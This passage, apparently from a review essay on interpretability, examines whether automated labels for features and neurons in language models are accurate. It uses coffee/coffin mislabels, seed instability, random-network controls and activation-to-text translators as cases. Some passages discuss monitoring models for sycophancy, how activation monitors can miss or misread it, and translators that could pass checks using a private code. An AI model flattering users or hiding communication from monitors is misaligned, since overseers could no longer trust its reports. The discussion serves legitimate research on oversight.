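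If the feature followed the shortcut in the first copy and the correct answer in the second, the result would be compatible with most of the theories. They would differ over a feature that persisted in the second copy because it helped the model reach correct answers, but that agreed with the shortcut more often on new problems. If content is whatever the feature depends on most, its content would be the shortcut's answer. Under a theory that bases content on what made the feature persist, its content would be the correct answer, and its frequent disagreements with that answer would be errors. If changing the feature made no difference to what the model did, the feature would have no content under a theory that requires the model to use it.

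## What a feature label asserts and how it can be tested

Researchers have worked hard to find cases in which truth and opinion differ, because it matters a great deal whether "truth" is the right label for a direction. Researchers don't study most features this closely. An autoencoder with 34 million features has far too many for people to examine, so a program writes nearly all the labels. Researchers then rely on labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "references to coffee" when they choose which features to monitor or steer.

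### How a program labels a feature

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe the usual procedure. A program runs the model on a large sample of text and collects passages that activate the feature, typically those that activate it most. A second language model reads these passages and writes a short description. It then receives new passages and, using only the description, predicts how active the feature will be at each token. The score is the correlation between the actual activations $a$ and the predicted ones $\hat a$:

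$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,\hat a)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_{\hat a}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and a score near 0 means that the description is no help.

Some recent scores come from Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, who labelled neurons and not autoencoder features. A neuron, in this sense, is a single hidden unit of one of the network's multi-layer perceptrons. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, and wrote a description of each. The team tested the descriptions in three ways:

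- **Detection.** A judge model that had only the description predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison was with random text.
- **Simulation.** The team disabled the neuron and substituted activations predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could have repaired, for the neuron's strong activations.
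- **Synthesis.** A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the easiest to pass with a wrong label. Suppose a feature responds only to the letters "coff", and its label is "references to coffee". Of 100 passages that activate it, 95 mention coffee and 5 mention coffins. A judge who uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature gets 95 of these right, along with 100 random passages that mention neither, for a score of 97.5%. If the testers instead used 100 passages about espresso that never contain the letters "coff" and 100 passages about coffins, the same judge would get every one wrong. A high score therefore means little until we know which passages the testers used.

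### Four claims behind a label

Someone who calls a feature "Golden Gate Bridge" may be making any of four claims, each stronger than the one before.

| Claim | What it means for the bridge feature | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The feature fires on such text | Passages about the bridge activate it | Activations on new passages about the bridge, in varied wording |
| It carries information about the topic | Its firing makes it more probable that a passage is about the bridge | How often it fires on bridge passages and on everything else, especially near misses |
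| The network uses it for that | Later layers rely on it when they process text about the bridge | Interventions whose effects the label predicts, at strengths the feature normally reaches |
| It represents the thing in the world | It is about the bridge itself, and can be wrong about it | A theory of content, and the facts about causes or training that the theory requires |

A feature can meet the weakest claim and almost entirely fail the next. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labeled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" that was active on 96.67% of tokens. Even if it is active on every token about climate change, finding it active raises the probability of that topic by a factor of only $1/0.9667 \approx 1.03$, or about 0.05 bits by Scarantino's measure. How strongly the feature activates may be more informative, but the label doesn't reveal that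 the feature is nearly always active.

A language model can have features that carry grammatical information but don't affect its choice of verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They found features for plural nouns, for plural subjects and for producing a plural verb. When they removed these features from the subject of a phrase like "the men in the park", the model continued with a singular verb. But some of the features that marked the noun as plural had no effect on the verb when altered. Features for singular nouns had less effect than the plural ones, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. A label such as "singular noun" could therefore be accurate about when a feature fires but misleading about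 how the model chooses a verb. Two larger models gave similar results.

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often state one kind of claim and offer evidence for another. They use a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrate it with a model's refusals:

- If activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer.
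- If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then they affect refusal under the conditions tested, though other prompts might give a different result.
- If a particular prompt has tricked the model into a harmful answer, one can ask what change would have made it refuse *that* prompt. This requires evidence about a case that never happened.

In their analysis, a description that predicts activations has only the first kind of support, while the claim that a feature corresponds to a named concept needs the last kind.

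None of this evidence reaches outside the network, so it can't establish that the bridge feature represents the bridge. Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory could support that claim, and so could Shea's, but only given evidence that the feature persisted because its link to the bridge contributed to the model's success. That evidence would come from the history of training, which a labelling program never examines. (On Egan's view, the label is acceptable if it suits the researcher's explanation.)

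### Coffee and coffins

Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers. They used existing autoencoders with about 32,000 features per layer, and labels that OpenAI's o4-mini had written. Their first example, a layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", matched its label. It fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and fired more strongly the more closely a sentence related to coffee. When they amplified the feature, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with "coffee" instead of "a margarita".

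A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" also fired on the start of "coffin". The team suppressed the feature and gave the model a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something. The unaltered model wrote about a coffin, while the altered model wrote about a casket. The feature's activations and its effect on the output were thus consistent with each other but not with the label. The altered model evidently still had information about what the five people were lowering, since it produced another word for it.

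Layer 29 is close to the output, where a model has to produce particular tokens, so a feature for a string of letters is unsurprising. But the team found a similar case in layer 18. A feature labelled as the word "Morocco" and related concepts also fired on "morsel" and "morals". Another, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, fired just as readily on a photographer's exposure settings. A third, supposedly for drinks such as wine and coffee, fired after "cup of" and "drank", even when the next word was "poison", and did not fire on "coffee" alone.

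Labels also failed to distinguish between neighbouring features. Layer 18 had five features whose labels mentioned coffee, including one for cafés and one for coffee's cultural significance. The team chose ten terms to suit each label and measured how all five features responded. The feature with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five sets of terms.

Ronge and colleagues chose these cases to show that failures are easy to find, and they don't estimate how common failures are. Their autoencoders were also about a thousand times smaller than Anthropic's largest, so we should expect coarser features. Several failures are still informative, because a better description would correct them. For example, "the letters 'coff'" fits both the activations and the effects of steering, so the fault in that case seems to lie in the original label rather than the feature.

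### What activates a feature and what it does

If a feature's effects on the output don't match the inputs that activate it, a better description of those inputs won't describe the effects. Ronge and colleagues amplified a feature for tennis while the model completed "My favorite sport is". The model answered baseball without amplification, soccer with a mention of basketball at a strength of 1, and tennis only at a strength of 2. Steering with a feature that fired on "Racing Pigeon" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at three different strengths.

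The tennis result is weaker evidence than it looks because the team generated only one continuation at each strength, with some randomness in word choice. A slight shift in the probabilities could have changed the answer from baseball to soccer. Measuring the probability of "tennis" would be a better test. The pigeon result is harder to explain this way because it persisted as the strength increased. As Grindrod notes, steering also usually pushes a feature beyond its normal range, and an effect that appears only outside that range is poor evidence of what the feature ordinarily does.

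A neuron's causes and effects are easy to distinguish. A neuron adds $a(x)\,\mathbf{v}$ to the residual stream, where the activation $a(x)$ depends on the input $x$ and the vector $\mathbf{v}$ is fixed. A label based on activating passages describes $a$ and ignores $\mathbf{v}$. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the token "John" both when the prompt concerns the password cracker John the Ripper and when it concerns John the Evangelist. The automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention "John". The neuron responds to two unrelated subjects but has the same effect in both cases. However, "John" is a good label only if it refers to the word, because the neuron could not represent the same person in both cases.

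An intervention can show that a component matters without making its role clear. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one region of a finch's brain stops its song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden loss disrupts other circuits that normally receive the region's signals, so someone who saw only the first experiment would overestimate the region's role in singing. Later layers of a language model can also compensate for an intervention, as Othello-GPT's did, and the amount of compensation varies with the prompt.

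Hu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state what operation a component performs, and to predict which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone. If the label "coffee" is correct for the feature in layer 29, suppressing the feature should make "espresso" less probable and leave "coffin" unaffected, whereas if the correct label is "the letters 'coff'", suppressing it should make "coffin" less probable and leave "espresso" unaffected. Hu and colleagues want researchers to build from such tests to an account of how several components work together, and then to repeat the tests on other networks and training runs.

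### A feature for sycophancy

Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear, whether or not it is true. Templeton and colleagues labeled one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet "sycophantic praise". It activates on effusive compliments, and when they amplified it, the model lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses".

A passage can be about the bridge. It can also be about sycophancy, as an essay on flattery is, but sycophancy is more often a way of writing or something the model itself is doing. The passages that activate a feature most may all be gushing compliments, which fit all three descriptions. Passages that fit only some of the descriptions would distinguish between them.

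| Test case | Effusive praise | The concept of sycophancy | The model's own sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A character in a novel pays a warm, deserved compliment | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| An essay condemns flattery and contains none | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| The model plainly agrees with a user's false claim in order to please him | Silent | Might fire | Fires |
| The model follows an instruction never to flatter the user | Silent | Fires | Silent |

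The steering result fits the first column at least as well as the last, because steering with a feature for gushing prose would also produce gushing prose. Anyone who used such a feature to monitor a model for sycophancy would miss cases where the model agrees with a falsehood without gushing, which are often more harmful.

If the feature does mark the model's own behaviour, it may not describe anything. A state that makes the model flatter people could be closer to an instruction, "flatter the user", than to a report that flattery is taking place. Unlike a report, an instruction can't be false, only unfulfilled. Mutual information can't distinguish the two because it is symmetric, so $I(F;B) = I(B;F)$ whether the feature $F$ causes the behaviour $B$ or responds to it. A theory that includes use has a better chance, because it makes content depend partly on whether later layers use the state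 as evidence or simply act on it.

Chalmers points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, a sycophancy feature could be active when a model is about to flatter someone or when it is avoiding flattery. This ambiguity may partly explain why Anthropic researchers found in 2024 that steering a feature related to discrimination can change what a model writes about discrimination without making the model reliably more or less biased.

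### Random seeds and random networks

Training an autoencoder begins with random numbers, which depend on a value called the seed. If the features it finds were already in the network, changing the seed should make little difference. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data and different seeds. In their main example, with about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. Some other autoencoder designs shared more features between seeds.

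The seeds may affect groups of features less than single features. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that individual features can be unstable even though the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. A subspace is the set of all activations that one can build from a given group of directions, and different groups can yield the same subspace. For example, one autoencoder might have features for coffee and tea where another has features for hot drinks and cafés. Features also depend on the size of the autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest autoencoder, two in the next and eleven in the largest.

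Some autoencoder features appear with only one training seed, which is a problem for the view that a particular feature represents something because the network uses it. The network's later layers are the same whichever autoencoder a researcher trains, so they may not use such a feature as a unit. The feature can still carry information, and amplifying it can change the output, but amplifying almost any direction strongly enough would do the same. A claim about what the network represents is easier to defend if it concerns a subspace that recurs across seeds, or if the researcher shows that later layers respond to the feature's direction in particular.

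A second check is to apply the same method to a network that has learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They compare this to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Joshi and colleagues add that automated labels can score highly on random structure.

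A high score on a random network may be accurate, since random weights preserve some information about the input, as they did in the untrained copy of Othello-GPT. But the score can't show that training produced the feature or that the network relies on it. To support either conclusion, researchers should find that the trained network scores clearly higher than the random one, particularly on tests of whether the network uses the feature.

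### The case for trusting labels

Neurons are parts of the network itself, so retraining the autoencoder with a different seed doesn't change them. Researchers turned to autoencoders because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, since many neurons seemed to respond to mixtures of unrelated things. In the small model it studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

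In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable. He divides each neuron's activity into two "poles", positive and negative, and estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to both better tools and changes in how engineers design networks.

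Much of Cammarata's case consists of finding better labels. One well-known neuron in an early image model responded to cats and to cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article, he now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. In a language model, a neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. The labelling tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text.

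These corrections make the labels more accurate about what the neurons do, but less about things in the world. "V shape" describes an image, and "'boat' comes next" describes a text. This weakens the case that the neuron represents cars. In other cases, it is unclear whether the neuron has a single job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this growth into related territory, which explains how the three came to share a neuron. But the label still has to list all three, as in the disjunction problem. He acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what one counts as a single thing and on how many weak activations one includes.

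Shone and Dunlap, in work for Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by examining what neurons output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and that its contribution means roughly the same across most layers. Their measurement differs from Cammarata's. It counts the "John" neuron as simple because the neuron contributes the same word on both subjects. Each fact is spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally concern something related to it.

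Evidence also suggests that a model depends mostly on the activations that are easiest to describe. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of their model to zero, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as autoencoder features do, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring autoencoders. However, inneratom-ai repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026) and found that bigger models need more neurons per token, though these make up a smaller share of the total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A complete explanation of one prediction could therefore become longer as models grow,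 even if every neuron had a perfect label.

Other researchers doubt that the essay changes much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings are understood. Hilton's estimate is compatible with Cammarata's, because knowing each neuron's main job is much less than knowing how millions of neurons work together.

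The most practical argument for trusting labels is that people can use them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap 2026), the researchers chose neurons by what activated them and what they contributed to the output, without training a classifier. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods. If the descriptions had been mostly wrong, these neurons should have done no better than chance. This supports the claim that the network uses such neurons in the ways described, though a neuron could be just as useful if it were about harmful writing rather than harm.

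### Translating activations into text

A feature's label is the same every time the feature fires. A newer approach, used by activation oracles, translates a whole activation into sentences about what the model is processing at that moment. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of explaining networks completely, which has proved difficult, to safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although Lindsey considers them too unreliable to be the main safeguard. The need for these tools is growing because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

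A translation is usually a sentence, so it can express things that a label can't, such as the difference between "flatter the user" and "don't flatter the user". It can also be false for two reasons. If the translator produces "the Golden Gate Bridge is closed today" when the bridge is open, it may have mistranslated the activation, or it may have correctly translated a state that is itself false. We can't determine which happened by checking the bridge.

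One possible test is to have another program turn the sentence back into an activation and compare the result with the original. This would measure how much information the sentence preserves, but two programs trained together could pass by using a private code. If they always used "teapot" to mean the bridge, the reconstruction could be perfect even though the English was wrong. A sentence that merely repeated the prompt might also do well, since the prompt determines the activation.

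The translator is itself a language model, so it may also be guessing. If it can recover that a user asked for a file to be deleted quietly, it may write "the model is hiding something" because such stories often involve concealment. Hewitt and colleagues' method for probes suggests a control. The researcher gives one translator the conversation alone and another the conversation and the activation, then compares how well each predicts what the model does next. Only the second translator's improvement over the first is evidence that it has read something from the activation. The researcher can also change the activation so that its translation changes, for example from "the user is a doctor" to "the user is a patient", and check whether the model's advice changes to match.

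A translation that passed all these tests would describe a state that carries information and that the model uses, but its wording could still go beyond the evidence. People usually write "the user is a doctor" and not "the user has claimed to be a doctor", so a translator trained on ordinary English will tend to produce the shorter sentence for either state. The difference matters to a monitor because a model that registers only the claim may have good reason to be cautious. A researcher could distinguish the two states by adding a message in which the user admits to lying. If the model believes the admission, a state about the user's profession should change, while a state about the original claim should stay the same. If the state stays the same, "the user is a doctor" was the wrong translation, even if it had predicted the model's earlier answers well.
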